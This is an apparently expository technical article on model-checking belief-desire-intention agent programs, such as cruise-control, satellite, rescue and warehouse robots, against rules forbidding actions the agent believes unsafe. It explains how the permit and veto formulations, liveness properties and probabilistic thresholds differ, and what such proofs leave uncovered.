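| B(ag, f) | f follows from the agent's stored information by the rules of its language | B(car, safe) |
| G(ag, f) | f is in the agent's set of goals | G(car, at_speed_limit) |
| A(ag, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it | A(car, accelerate) |
| I(ag, f) | f is one of the agent's goals and it has selected a plan for f | I(car, at_speed_limit) |
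| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment, which may be a simulation | P(safe) |

The temporal operators U and R each join two properties, φ and ψ. φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ becomes true at some moment and φ holds at every moment before it. φ R ψ ("release") is true if φ holds for ever, or holds up to and including a moment when ψ is also true. ◇φ can then be defined as "true U φ", and □φ as "φ R false", which requires φ to hold for ever because false is never true.

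The main restriction is that f must be atomic. It may be `safe` or `at(2,1)`, but it may not contain "not", "implies" or "eventually", so B(car, ¬bad) and B(car, φ ⇒ ◇bad) both break the grammar. Dennis and colleagues call the operators "shallow". The checker looks them up like labels in the agent's state, without using a theory of belief, because agent languages do not usually implement a full logic of belief.

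Beliefs about beliefs cannot be stated directly, for the same reason. Suppose a car may hand over control only if it believes that the driver believes they are now in charge. An engineer has to add a statement such as `driver_aware` and have some component decide when it is true.

The language also lacks a "for all" quantifier. To state that a search robot visits every square of a three-by-three grid, Dennis and colleagues had to join nine statements with "and". A rule about every goal φ likewise becomes one formula for each goal in the program.

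Later work has eased some of these limits. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) lists a further form, ID(ag, f), which is true when the agent intends to take the action f. With it, an engineer can write a rule about the actions the ambulance intends to take as well as its goals. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster extended AJPF to export models of agent programs to two other model checkers, Spin and PRISM, which support richer property languages. But a richer language cannot describe a belief that the program never forms. If an agent stores only `safe`, its memory holds no forecast that B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) could describe.

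### What engineers check in its place

For the cruise-control program, Dennis and colleagues checked

□(A accelerate → B safe)

The requirement is that whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. For a version that can change lanes, the check was that the car moves right only if it believes `safe_right` and left only if it believes `safe_left`.

These formulas fit the grammar because the forecast is made outside the logic, in the calculation that sets the label `safe`. That calculation assumes the worst case, in which the following car accelerates as hard as it can for one reaction time and then brakes at the weakest rate allowed, while the car in front brakes as hard as possible. The gap is safe if the following car would still stop short of the car in front. This is a conditional prediction of the kind that B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) describes, but the agent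 receives only the result. Dennis and colleagues state that they assume the calculation is correct.

The formula for acceleration also concerns the car's actions, not its intentions. An agent that had selected a plan to cause a collision, and was waiting for an opportunity to carry it out, would satisfy this formula while it waited, even though it would break the 2013 rule.

A third change is easy to overlook. The requirement forbids an action that the agent believes to be unsafe, whereas the cruise-control formula forbids an action unless the agent believes it to be safe. For an action a, the two versions are:

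- **Veto rule:** □(A a → ¬B unsafe_a). The agent does not take the action if it believes the action is unsafe.
- **Permit rule:** □(A a → B safe_a). The agent takes the action only if it believes the action is safe.

The veto rule translates the requirement literally. It would be worthless for the cruise-control program, which has no belief called `unsafe`. The formula □(A accelerate → ¬B unsafe) would be true of any program with the same vocabulary, even one that accelerated with no guard. Dennis and colleagues instead checked the permit rule, which a program without the guard would fail.

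An agent that satisfies the permit rule also satisfies the veto rule, provided it never believes that the same action is both safe and unsafe. AJPF treats the words "safe" and "unsafe" as different strings, not as opposites, so an engineer whose program uses both has to check separately that the agent never holds both beliefs about the same action.

### Three awkward agents

The two rules give different results for agents that meet the requirement without deserving to.

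| Agent | Permit rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, but has no beliefs | fails | passes |
| Never acts | passes | passes |
| Believes "safe" when it chooses, "unsafe" when it acts | fails | fails |
| Believes "safe" when it chooses, has no opinion when it acts | fails | passes |

An agent with no beliefs fails the permit rule only if it needs evidence to believe `safe`. Gwendolen programs can draw conclusions from the absence of a belief, which is known as the closed-world assumption. In the cruise-control program, the rule for `can_accelerate` requires positive evidence about the gap but relies on the absence of beliefs about the driver. If the programmer had instead treated the gap as safe unless the agent believed there was a hazard, an agent with no beliefs would conclude that every gap was safe and pass the permit rule. A reviewer therefore has to read the rules that produce `safe`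 as well as the formula that uses it.

The percept operator offers some further protection. The property □(P hazard → ◇B hazard) requires that whenever the sensors report a hazard, the agent eventually believes there is one. A program that discarded hazard reports would violate this property. Dennis and colleagues mention using the operator similarly, to check how the agent and its interpreter together respond to an available percept. The property does not protect against hazards that the sensors never report.

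The table assumes that the checker compares each action with the agent's beliefs at the moment it acts. AJPF only approximates this. According to the 2011 paper by Dennis and colleagues, it generally evaluates properties only at the end of a whole reasoning cycle, which keeps the search smaller. It therefore misses the change when a belief disappears and returns within one cycle. A(car, accelerate) also remains true until some other action changes the environment. If the car accelerates while it believes `safe` and then loses that belief, a check before its next action could report a violation even though the choice was sound.

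In the cruise-control experiments, percepts changed only when the agent acted. A belief based on percepts therefore could not change between the choice of a plan and its first action, but could change between the first action and the second. Programmers can unintentionally make this more likely by locking an intention, as the lane-changing program does, so that its steps run one after another without interference from the agent's other intentions. If a locked plan contains two actions, the guard that justified the first may no longer hold at the second.

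The remedy is to test again, which is possible in the structure that Dennis and colleagues describe because every step of an intention has its own guard. Their example is a cleaning robot that intends to go to a room and then vacuum it. The first step requires the robot to believe that the room is dirty, but the second step's guard is always true. If someone cleans the room in the meantime, the robot can still vacuum it. That does no harm, but a robot that tested for people only before setting off could start a dangerous machine beside someone who had since walked in.

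An engineer can also apply the permit rule to the intention, by writing □(ID a → B safe_a). This is stricter, because an intention can last for many cycles and the agent has to drop it as soon as it stops believing the action is safe. The rule also catches an agent that intends harm but has not yet had the chance to act.

An agent that never acts satisfies every version of the rule, and no rewording of a safety property will exclude it.

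### Liveness, and harm by omission

To exclude the idle agent, an engineer has to add a liveness property. *Verifying autonomous systems* does pair the two ideas: the agent should avoid situations that it believes are bad, and should always try to achieve its goals to the best of its knowledge and ability. For cruise control, the second half could take this form:

□((B can_accelerate ∧ ¬B at_speed_limit) → ◇(A accelerate ∨ ¬B can_accelerate ∨ B at_speed_limit))

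The symbol ∧ means "and". Whenever the car believes it can accelerate and does not believe it has reached the limit, it eventually accelerates, unless one of those conditions changes first. A car violates this property if it sits on a clear road and never accelerates while both conditions hold.

An agent can satisfy a liveness property about its beliefs, such as ◇B good, by jumping to conclusions. Dennis and colleagues describe two versions of a robot that lifts rubble off a survivor. One concludes that the person is free once it has moved some rubble. The other keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. They could prove that the hasty robot, once it receives a message with the survivor's position, eventually believes the person is free. They could not prove this of the careful robot, since its sensors might never report a clear area, so they proved only that it eventually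 intends to free the person or believes them free. The stronger theorem holds for the worse rescuer, so a liveness property about what the agent intends or does is often more informative than one about what it ends up believing.

"Eventually" also sets no deadline. A robot that waits a week before it begins to lift the rubble still satisfies the property, just like one that begins at once. The grammar cannot express elapsed time, so an engineer who wants a deadline has to supply it as a belief, such as one that a timer adds when too much time has passed.

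An agent can cause harm by omission without breaking the safety rules, for the same reason that an idle agent satisfies them. A robot that believes a person is trapped but stays where it is takes no action that it believes to be unsafe. The cruise-control formula has a similar gap. It applies only when the car accelerates, and on that reading it would still be true if someone deleted the plan that makes the car brake. The car could then roll into the vehicle ahead without ever having accelerated unsafely.

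An engineer can cover omissions in two ways. The first is to state a duty as a further property, such as that whenever the car stops believing the gap is safe, it eventually brakes, believes the driver is braking, or believes the gap is safe again. The second is to count waiting as an action and give the agent beliefs about whether waiting is safe, so that a robot that waits while believing this to be unsafe violates the veto rule. With the second method, however, the rule forbids everything when the agent believes that waiting and all the alternatives are unsafe.

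Both methods depend on someone deciding which omissions matter. An engineer can write a rule for every action in an agent program because the list of actions is short, but there is no such list of the things an agent might fail to do.

### Belief as high probability

So far a belief has been either present or absent. Many robots store probabilities instead, and one way to apply the requirement to them is to set a threshold. The agent counts as believing a statement if it assigns that statement a probability above, say, 90 per cent. Philosophers call this view of belief the Lockean thesis, after John Locke.

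Suppose a delivery robot calculates that crossing a corridor carries a 30 per cent risk of hitting someone. With a belief threshold of 90 per cent, it believes neither that crossing is unsafe nor that crossing is safe, because the probabilities, 30 and 70 per cent, are both below the threshold. The veto rule therefore lets it cross, but the permit rule stops it. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the robot believes that crossing is safe, so both rules let it cross.

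| Threshold for belief | Risk allowed by the permit rule | Risk allowed by the veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 50% | up to 50% |
| 90% | below 10% | up to 90% |
| 99% | below 1% | up to 99% |

Raising the threshold means the agent needs more certainty before it believes anything, which tightens the permit rule but loosens the veto rule. If an engineer set the threshold at 99 per cent to make the robot more careful, the veto rule would allow actions that were almost certain to hurt someone. For agents of this kind, the literal wording of the requirement gives very little protection, and the permit rule with a high threshold is much better.

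Even the permit rule covers only one act at a time. Suppose the threshold is 98 per cent and the robot crosses 100 corridors, each with a 99 per cent chance of no accident. It believes that each crossing is safe, so it never breaks the rule. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, each crossing would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of no accident.

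This result assumes that the risk of each crossing is independent of the others. If all the risk came from one hidden fault that was either always present or always absent, the chance of at least one accident could remain at 1 per cent, but every crossing would go wrong if the fault were present. In either case, an engineer who cares about a robot's whole working life has to limit its accumulated risk as well as the risk of each act.

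The example also shows that belief above a threshold does not obey KD45. In that logic, an agent that believes each of 100 statements also believes that all of them are true together. The robot believes each crossing is safe, but it assigns a probability of only 37 per cent to all of them being safe. This is the lottery paradox, in which someone can be nearly certain that each ticket will lose while knowing that one will win. A proof that relies on KD45 therefore does not carry over to an agent whose beliefs are probabilities above a threshold.

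### Comparing the options

A rule that compares risks needs no threshold. The one that *Verifying autonomous systems* proposes as future work rules out any option that the agent believes to be riskier than another. In symbols, an agent may choose a only if, for every available option b,

Pr(bad | a) ≤ Pr(bad | b)

where Pr(bad | a) is the probability that the agent itself assigns to a bad outcome if it does a.

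This rule can always be met, since at least one option in any finite list has the lowest risk. It also forbids some omissions. If waiting is on the list, and the robot believes that a trapped person is more likely to die if it waits than if it lifts the rubble, the rule forbids it to wait. The list of options is therefore part of the specification, because the rule doesn't apply to waiting if the programmer leaves it off. Including waiting can also cause a problem. For a parked car, waiting may always be the least risky option, and the rule would then never let the car move.

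AJPF's property language cannot express the rule, because its belief operator takes no numbers. Dennis and colleagues began to link AJPF to PRISM, which calculates probabilities, but for a different purpose. They hoped to prove, for example, that if sensor data is correct 98 per cent of the time and actions succeed 98 per cent of the time, then 97 per cent of the time the agent never believes it has reached a bad state. The probabilities describe the sensors and motors, while the agent's own beliefs remain yes or no. Such a theorem would show how often the agent comes to believe that something is wrong, but not whether it weighed a 30 per cent risk properly before it acted.

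### What can be proved about programs with degrees of belief

The comparative rule needs a program that stores and uses probabilities. Belle and Levesque proposed a language for such programs in 2015. In their belief programs, every action and sensor reading may be unreliable, and every test refers to how strongly the agent believes something. In *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022), Liu and Lakemeyer studied when a computer can decide whether a belief program has a stated property.

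The example is a robot that moves along a line in search of coffee at position 2. It starts by believing that it is equally likely to be at position 0 or 1. When it tries to move one step east, it has an even chance of staying where it is. It senses for coffee when unsure of its position, moves when confident enough, and stops once certain that it has arrived. Typical questions are whether it will eventually become certain, and how likely it is to do so within two steps.

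The first question has no time limit, and most results for such questions are negative. Liu and Lakemeyer prove that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program, even under severe restrictions on how actions and sensors work.

| Chances of each outcome or reading | Effects of actions | Time covered by the property | Can an algorithm decide every case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| may depend on the situation | do not depend on the situation | unlimited | no |
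| do not depend on the situation | may depend on the situation, but only locally | unlimited | no |
| do not depend on the situation | do not depend on the situation | unlimited | left open |
| no restriction | no restriction | fixed number of steps | yes |

An action's effects are local if they change only the things named in the action. For example, moving a block from one place to another affects only the block and the two places. If probabilities cannot depend on the situation, the robot cannot usefully sense anything, because a sensor is useful only if its readings vary with the situation. The problem remains undecidable even without sensors.

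The proof of the result in the first row uses a probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states. The machine reads a sequence of letters, and each letter moves it at random from one state to another. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can always decide whether some sequence of letters takes such a machine to one of a set of marked states with at least a given probability. Liu and Lakemeyer show how to turn any such machine into a belief program. Each letter becomes an action, and the agent's degrees of belief about its own state equal the machine's probabilities. The program keeps choosing actions until the agent's belief that it is in a marked state reaches the given probability. An algorithm that could always decide whether the belief ever reaches that level would also solve the problem about the machine, so no such algorithm exists.

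If the marked states are the unsafe ones, the undecidable question is whether the agent can ever come to believe, to a given degree, that it is in danger. A veto rule with a threshold depends on questions of this kind. A checker can search every combination of yes-or-no beliefs, but when beliefs come in degrees, each action or reading can produce a new set of probabilities, and the search may never end. The theorem rules out a method that is certain to work for all programs, though a proof for a particular program may still be possible.

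If the property covers only a fixed number of steps, the problem becomes decidable. There are then finitely many sequences of actions to consider, although there may still be infinitely many starting situations. Liu and Lakemeyer group together the situations that behave alike, which gives a finite number of groups that existing model checkers, including PRISM, can examine. In the coffee example, the programmer states only that the robot actually starts at position 0 or somewhere west of it, which gives three groups: position 0, position −1, and everywhere further west.

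From position 0, the robot has a 5 per cent chance of becoming certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. It has a 50 per cent chance of moving to position 1, where the sensor has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly reporting coffee. The robot believes that its sensor is perfect, so one such report makes it certain. In this example, any certainty the robot reaches within two steps is mistaken. From the other starting positions, the chance of becoming certain within two steps is zero.

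An engineer could use the same method to check that, over the next 50 steps, a robot never takes an action to which it assigns more than a 1 per cent risk, as long as the program records each action and its assigned risk. The result would cover only those 50 steps. AJPF can prove a permit rule for runs of any length, but only for agents with yes-or-no beliefs, and for these agents the acceptable level of risk is set outside the program it checks.

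## Checking every run of an agent program

To prove a permit rule for runs of any length, AJPF has to examine every situation in which the agent might have to choose. An engineer can list the few beliefs through which the cruise-control agent learns about the road, even though nobody can list everything a car may meet there.

### From a list of beliefs to a counterexample

Dennis and colleagues set out the procedure in their 2014 paper. For the cruise-control agent it runs as follows:

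1. The engineers read the code of the abstraction engine and note every belief it can add or remove. Special symbols mark these instructions, so the list, which here has four entries, is easy to extract.
2. They replace the abstraction engine, the control software and the car with a short Java program called a verification environment. Each time the agent acts, this program picks a new combination of the four beliefs at random. If agents exchange messages, it picks those at random too.
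3. They write the property in AJPF's language and start the agent inside AJPF.
4. AJPF tries every possible outcome of each random pick, and either returns a counterexample or establishes that there is none.

Because the environment contains no model of traffic, it can report a safe gap, then an unsafe one, then a safe one again, faster than could happen on a real road. This makes a pass more convincing, because the input sequences that AJPF tried include the real ones. But a counterexample may depend on inputs that could never occur, which makes failures harder to interpret. The engineers then have to either add a plan for the odd case or state an assumption that rules it out.

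AJPF searches for a run that violates the property. For the cruise-control agent, this is a run in which the agent at some moment accelerates without believing that the gap is safe. AJPF turns this description into a small automaton that changes state alongside the program. Each state in the counts that Dennis and colleagues report is therefore a program state paired with an automaton state, so the same program can have a different count for each property.

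Assumptions about the environment also go into the formula, in the form "if the assumption holds, then so does the property", so anyone who reads the theorem can see which assumptions it depends on. Adding these assumptions makes the automaton larger, which is why Dennis and colleagues could not check the satellite's recovery with assumptions about all three thrusters.

### The cruise-control agent

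The agent for a single lane has seven plans. In the table, "can accelerate" means the agent believes the gap is safe and does not believe the driver is using either pedal.

| Event | Condition on the agent's beliefs | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts the goal of being at the speed limit | It can accelerate | Accelerates, then waits |
| It adopts the goal of being at the speed limit | It cannot accelerate | Suspends the goal until it can |
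| It comes to believe it is at the limit | It can accelerate | Maintains its speed |
| It stops believing it is at the limit | It does not already have the goal | Adopts the goal again |
| It stops believing the gap is safe | The driver is not braking | Brakes |
| The driver presses the accelerator | The gap is safe and the driver is not braking | Accelerates |
| The driver presses the brake | None | Brakes |

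Two of the seven plans make the car accelerate, and the conditions of both require a safe gap, so a careful reader could guess that the property holds. The search adds assurance about timing, because the agent tests a plan's condition when it selects the plan but acts later, and other events may have triggered other plans in between.

Dennis and colleagues first ran the agent in a simple simulation of two cars. They then used AJPF to prove the permit rule for acceleration. The search covered 7,127 states and took 6 minutes 57 seconds on a laptop. The four inputs have only 16 combinations, so most of the states differ in the agent's goals, its half-finished plans or the state of the automaton.

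In some of the 16 combinations, the driver presses the brake and the accelerator at once. Under the plans in the table, the agent then brakes, because pressing the brake always triggers braking, while pressing the accelerator has no effect if the agent believes the driver is braking.

The second version of the agent can change lanes. It follows the British Highway Code, so it keeps to the left-hand lane except to overtake on the right. Its abstraction engine can supply seven beliefs, which gives 128 combinations, including one in which the car is in both the leftmost and the rightmost lane and has just changed lane. Dennis and colleagues intended the belief that there is a car ahead to arrive before the agent would need to slow down, but they checked the program with the beliefs arriving in any order.

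Proving the permit rules for changing lane meant searching 8,366 states, which took 23 minutes 19 seconds. This search had 17 per cent more states than the first but took more than three times as long, so the average time per state rose from about 0.06 to 0.17 seconds. Dennis and colleagues explain that the time depends on how much work the agent program does to reach each new state.

Other researchers had already proved that a car avoids collisions if it accelerates only when the gap satisfies a certain formula. Dennis and colleagues added goals and the rules of the road to the decision-maker, and used both checks only to find out whether these additions could ever make it break that constraint. The checks show that the additions cannot, as long as the belief `safe` is correct.

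### A satellite program that had passed its tests

The satellite program is a harder test of the method, because its programmers did not write it with verification in mind. A satellite in low orbit is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes at each pass, so it must handle many faults without help from the ground. This one has thrusters on three axes, with two fuel lines each. If one line breaks, the agent switches to the other. If that one breaks too, it abandons the manoeuvre and waits for new instructions.

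Dennis and colleagues tested the program before verifying it. In simulation, a "gremlin" agent broke pieces of hardware at chosen moments. In a laboratory, people pushed model satellites off course by hand. The team ran AJPF only once the system worked, and they then had to add several plans to handle information that changed very quickly. In one case, the agent had already abandoned its manoeuvre when it learned that a thruster had just broken. In another, it had repaired a thruster and then received a report that the thruster was broken again.

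*Verifying autonomous systems* describes another error, in which a satellite could try to go to two places at once. This could happen if a message told it to move to a different position while it was recovering from a broken fuel line, because its goals and plans could interact. The team discovered the error when they tried and failed to prove that the satellite would always eventually get onto its path.

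These errors are better evidence for the method than any of the successful proofs, because the method found them in a working program that competent people had already tested. A gremlin breaks things only when someone triggers it, whereas AJPF tries a break after every action. However, the errors occurred because the agent had no suitable plan or had two conflicting goals, not because it chose an action it believed to be unsafe.

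The state counts for the final program belong to properties of very different strength:

| Faults allowed | Property, assuming that the planner and the controls work | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 12 s |
| Any of three thrusters | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position, or believes that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
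| One thruster, always repairable | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s |

The property in the second row is weak because an agent that noticed a broken thruster and did nothing would satisfy it. The third row gives a more useful guarantee but covers fewer faults.

Dennis and colleagues also verified a group of four satellites and a fifth agent, the leader, which assigns them positions in a line or a square. They checked the leader and one follower separately, each with random messages in place of the other agents, rather than modelling the whole group at once. If every satellite responds, the leader eventually believes that the group has formed a line. The search that verified this covered 1,381 states and took 18 minutes. When the group had to form a square first and then a line, the search covered 3,333 states and took an hour and 5 minutes. They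 left thruster failures out of these checks to save time.

One result about the follower has the same form as a permit rule, with sending a message as the action and believing it as the condition. The proof shows that the follower deliberately tells the leader it is holding its position only if it believes that it is (602 states, 4 minutes 41 seconds). The same technique can verify honesty as well as safety if the programmer can list the messages in advance.

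### The search-and-rescue robots

The search robot explores a grid and may leave once it has either found a person or visited every square. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. They repeated the check on larger grids:

| Grid | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 52 | 31 s |
| 4 × 4 | 87 | 1 min 38 s |
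| 5 × 5 | 132 | 4 min 48 s |
| 6 × 6 | 187 | 14 min 6 s |

Each additional square adds exactly five states, but the checking time roughly triples whenever the grid gains a row and a column. If that continued, a 10 × 10 grid would have only 507 states but would take most of a day to check. A faster interpreter could remove much of this delay, but it could not prevent the rapid growth in the number of states in the satellite example.

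Another proof shows that a property of an agent's beliefs can hold even when those beliefs are false. On the 3 × 3 grid, Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square (13 states, 14 seconds). The robot has no position sensor. Its program records a new position as part of the plan that moves it. If the wheels jammed, the robot would stay in one square but come to believe it had visited all nine, and the property would still hold. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that handling location this way would be dangerous in practice, and say they did it to keep the example simple.

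They also used the robots to show how to avoid searching the combined system. They checked separately that the searcher eventually sends a message once it believes it has found someone (52 states, 18 seconds), and that the robot that lifts rubble, once it receives such a message, eventually believes the person is free (28 states, 7 seconds). An automatic theorem prover then derived the result for the pair from these two results and the assumption that messages always arrive. Checking both robots together took 254 states and 78 seconds. The difference is small here, but it matters much more for larger teams because the number of combined states can grow as the product of the agents' separate states.

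### The unmanned aircraft

For the aircraft agent, *Verifying autonomous systems* gives the formulas but no state counts or times. The team built a simulated environment with three parts: a sensor unit that reports other aircraft, a navigation manager that reports on the flight path, and an air traffic controller for the aerodrome. They then used AJPF to verify the agent against the three Rules of the Air. The formulas for the first and third rules are:

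□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

□(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)

Both formulas relate one belief to another, and neither mentions an action or an intention. The first has no ◇, so whenever the agent believes that something is approaching, it must at the same moment believe that its direction is to the right. A real aircraft takes time to turn, so this formula is reasonable only if `direction` means the direction the agent has chosen, not the heading the aircraft has reached.

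The formula about taxiing is closer to a permit rule. If the aircraft taxis only when the agent decides to, the agent's belief that it is taxiing is a fair substitute for its choice to taxi. An engineer could avoid the substitution by writing the rule with the action operator, as Dennis and colleagues did for the car.

### Which results are instances of the requirement

Few of these theorems state that an agent never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, or something stricter.

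| Agent | Property | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Car, single lane | Accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe | Permit rule, so an instance of the requirement |
| Car, several lanes | Changes lane only if it believes the move is safe | Permit rule, so an instance of the requirement |
| Satellite follower | Reports its position only if it believes the report | Permit rule, but about honesty |
| Aircraft | Believes it has clearance whenever it believes it is taxiing | Belief, standing in for a choice |
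| Aircraft | Believes its direction is right whenever it believes something is approaching | Belief, standing in for a choice |
| Satellite | Eventually believes it is holding its position | Belief |
| Search robot | Believes it can leave only if it believes it has found someone or the area is empty | Belief |
| Lifting robot | Eventually intends to free a trapped person, or believes they are free | Intention, as a duty to act |

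The first two results imply the requirement only for the actions they name, again assuming that the agent's beliefs don't contradict each other. For example, neither result rules out braking hard when a lorry is close behind, and the single-lane agent has no belief about the road behind it that could make braking "unsafe".

The other theorems are still useful, since a robot that leaves without believing it has searched everywhere is defective, and a satellite that never reaches its position has failed its mission. But the evidence that these methods can establish the requirement comes mainly from the two versions of the cruise-control agent, both small programs that the researchers wrote themselves.

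### Three warehouse robots

Later researchers have tried to check larger systems. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) reports that the most complicated example in a comparison of AJPF with two other model checkers had 408 states. vGOAL is a language for specifying the decisions of autonomous agents with beliefs and goals. Yang and Holvoet wrote a program that generates all the reachable states of a vGOAL specification and passes them to two established model checkers, NuSMV, which gives yes-or-no results, and Storm, which calculates probabilities.

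Because this approach relies on a translation, Yang and Holvoet prove mathematically that the generated model behaves the same way as the specification. Their translator also reuses the code that makes the robots' decisions at run time.

Their example is a real system of three mobile robots that carry workpieces across a warehouse. A robot can pick up, drop, move and charge, and any of these actions can fail. A failed move may be a harmless docking error or may disable the robot. With one delivery per robot, the model had 1,799 states, and generating and checking it took about a minute and a half. With three deliveries each, in a mixed order, it had 45,743 states and took 7 hours 21 minutes, about 94 per cent of which was spent generating the model. The model for one robot alone with three deliveries had at most 142 states, so most of the growth came from the ways the three robots' actions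 can combine.

To find errors sooner, Yang and Holvoet replaced the large check with eleven small ones, which took 25 minutes in total. Three of these examined each robot alone, and the other eight covered every way of giving each robot a single delivery. Any error they reveal is real, but Yang and Holvoet do not prove that a system that passes all eleven would pass the full check. The small checks are therefore a good way to look for faults during development, but engineers would still need the full check for a proof.

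The two safety properties in this example concern the robot's state rather than its choices. One requires the robot to believe that its battery is at one of two acceptable levels, and the other requires it to believe that it is at some known location other than number 9. Both resemble □B¬bad. A battery drained by a fault would violate the first property even if the robot had chosen well throughout. Neither property covers two robots being in the same place, although the robots must reserve locations to avoid collisions.

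### A stopping agent for a nuclear inspection robot

Other engineers have kept the verified agent small and placed it alongside software that nobody can verify in the same way. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) does this for a four-wheeled robot intended to inspect nuclear sites. Standard navigation software chooses the route and drives the robot, but it relies on estimates of the robot's position and can occasionally produce an unsafe movement. A separate Gwendolen agent receives laser measurements and has a single plan. When it comes to believe that an obstacle is too close (within 5 centimetres), it sends a stop instruction and records the belief `stopped`.

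A third component, the relay, sits between the navigation software and the wheels. It normally passes on speed commands, but sends a speed of zero instead after a request to stop. Benjumea and colleagues modelled the relay in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it behaves this way. The proof covers the Dafny model, but the robot runs a Python version.

With AJPF, they verified this property of the agent:

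□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)

The formula means that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. This result is weaker than it appears, because the plan itself adds the belief `stopped` directly after the instruction to stop. If a programmer deleted the instruction and left the rest of the plan, the robot would keep driving and the property would still be true. Checking a formula with the action operator, □(B too_close → ◇A stop_moving), would reveal the deletion.

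Another doubt is that the verification environment Benjumea and colleagues published supplies only one belief at random, `stopped`. Unless other code supplies `too_close`, the agent never believes that it is too close during the check, and the formula would hold for any program. A simple precaution is to ask AJPF to prove that the agent never believes `too_close`. That proof should fail, and the counterexample would confirm that the search included runs in which the agent holds this belief.

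The original safety requirement required the robot to stop "immediately". AJPF cannot express time limits, so Benjumea and colleagues replaced the word with "eventually" and acknowledge the loss. They suggest following earlier work on vehicle platooning (automated convoys), in which researchers extracted the agent's code to check real-time properties separately.

For this robot, testing provides the better evidence. In a laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the path of the moving robot, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. In simulation, the agent stopped the robot so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software. The team warns that a stationary robot is not necessarily safe, because it may have stopped beside a hazard.

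The design can apply something like the veto rule to a system that has no readable beliefs. The navigation software can choose any movement, but the relay blocks it once the agent has asked for a stop. To establish the rule for the whole robot, engineers would need to prove that the agent always asks for a stop when it believes an obstacle is too close, and that the relay then always blocks movement. Benjumea and colleagues have proved the second part for their model of the relay, but the formula above does not quite establish the first.

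### How large the agent can be

Dennis and colleagues called the full AJPF system relatively slow when they introduced it in 2011. Yang and Holvoet, citing the same paper, report that AJPF needed 9 hours for a property that the model checker Spin verified in 65 seconds. In 2014, Dennis and colleagues still described speed as the most urgent problem.

Faster tools help, but they don't change how the number of combinations grows. Yang and Holvoet used established model checkers and still needed more than seven hours to check three robots with nine deliveries between them. A warehouse may have dozens of robots working all day.

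Fisher keeps the verified part small because, as he told Muehlhauser, verifying a very large agent is probably infeasible. He hoped that 1,000 logical rules, or even 100, could do the work of 100,000 nodes in a network. He also said that his group puts planning into separate, lower-level modules. The agent calls these modules and chooses between the plans they return.

The satellite example shows a drawback of this division. A separate module calculates the route to each position and gives it a name, and the agent passes the name on without examining the route. Dennis and colleagues could therefore use a single dummy name, `plan`, for every possible route in the proofs, which kept the search small. But the proofs would still hold if the module returned a route straight through another satellite. The agent has no beliefs about routes, so it would not have chosen an action it believed to be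 unsafe.

An engineer who wants a smaller agent must therefore decide which judgements to move out of it, and the agent will then rely on those judgements without checking them. In the most extreme case, the agent would receive a list of options already labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and pick one labelled "safe". A computer could verify that agent in seconds, but the system's safety would depend almost entirely on whether the labels were correct.

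### What a passed check leaves untested

The shortened list of inputs limits what each proof covers. The satellite's position could take any of eight values, but the proofs about a single satellite used only one, the middle of a line. AJPF gives no warning if someone overlooks a belief that the abstraction engine can send, so Dennis and colleagues want to automate the choice of inputs.

They drew up the list of possible messages similarly, by looking for every instruction to send a message in the other agents' code. The list covers the messages those agents can send if they work properly and nobody interferes. Dennis and colleagues say they did not consider corrupted messages, unknown agents or malicious agents that send conflicting instructions. An attacker who could send the satellites a message not on the list would put them in a situation that AJPF never examined.

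The interpreter is a less obvious source of error. AJPF runs the actual Gwendolen interpreter, so many of its faults would show up during a check. But AJPF also relies on the interpreter to determine what the agent believes. Dennis and colleagues explain in the 2011 paper that the same procedure decides whether a plan's guard is satisfied and whether a belief in the property is true. If a fault made this procedure report `safe` when nothing in the agent's memory supported it, the agent would accelerate, AJPF would look up the belief with the same faulty procedure, and the check would pass. The 2014 proofs also assume that the interpreter adds sensor information to the agent's beliefs at suitable points in its cycle.

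The formula can be wrong too. Dennis and colleagues report that the leader of the satellite group never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions at once. But the formula they print is false only if the leader believes it has assigned the satellite to the left, middle and right of the line all at once, so a leader that believed it had assigned it to just the left and middle would pass. This may be only a misprint, but a model checker cannot detect the error because it has nothing to compare the formula with. Someone has to check each formula against the English sentence, preferably someone who didn't write the formula.

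A proof applies to one version of a program, so engineers have to run the check again if they change a plan. An agent that learns new plans while it operates would change its own program after the proof. Dennis and colleagues suggest building the check into the agent, so that it could assess whether a new plan breaks its safety constraints before adopting it. Because the searches take minutes or hours on a laptop, this would work better for a satellite that has time to wait than for a car that has to decide before the next junction.

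## When the agent believes every option is unsafe

Suppose a driverless car on a motorway finds timber across its lane, with a lorry close behind and a motorcycle alongside. It believes that braking, swerving and carrying on are all unsafe. The veto rule and the permit rule then both forbid all three.

If a car is heading towards timber in the road and its agent believes all three of its options are unsafe, including carrying on, the model checker's result depends on whether the engineers counted carrying on as an action. If they did, the checker will find a counterexample for every program, because a moving car always does one of the three. If they didn't, only programs that choose no action will pass, and the car will then hit the timber at its present speed. Similarly, an aircraft that is running out of fuel will come down whether or not the agent chooses where.

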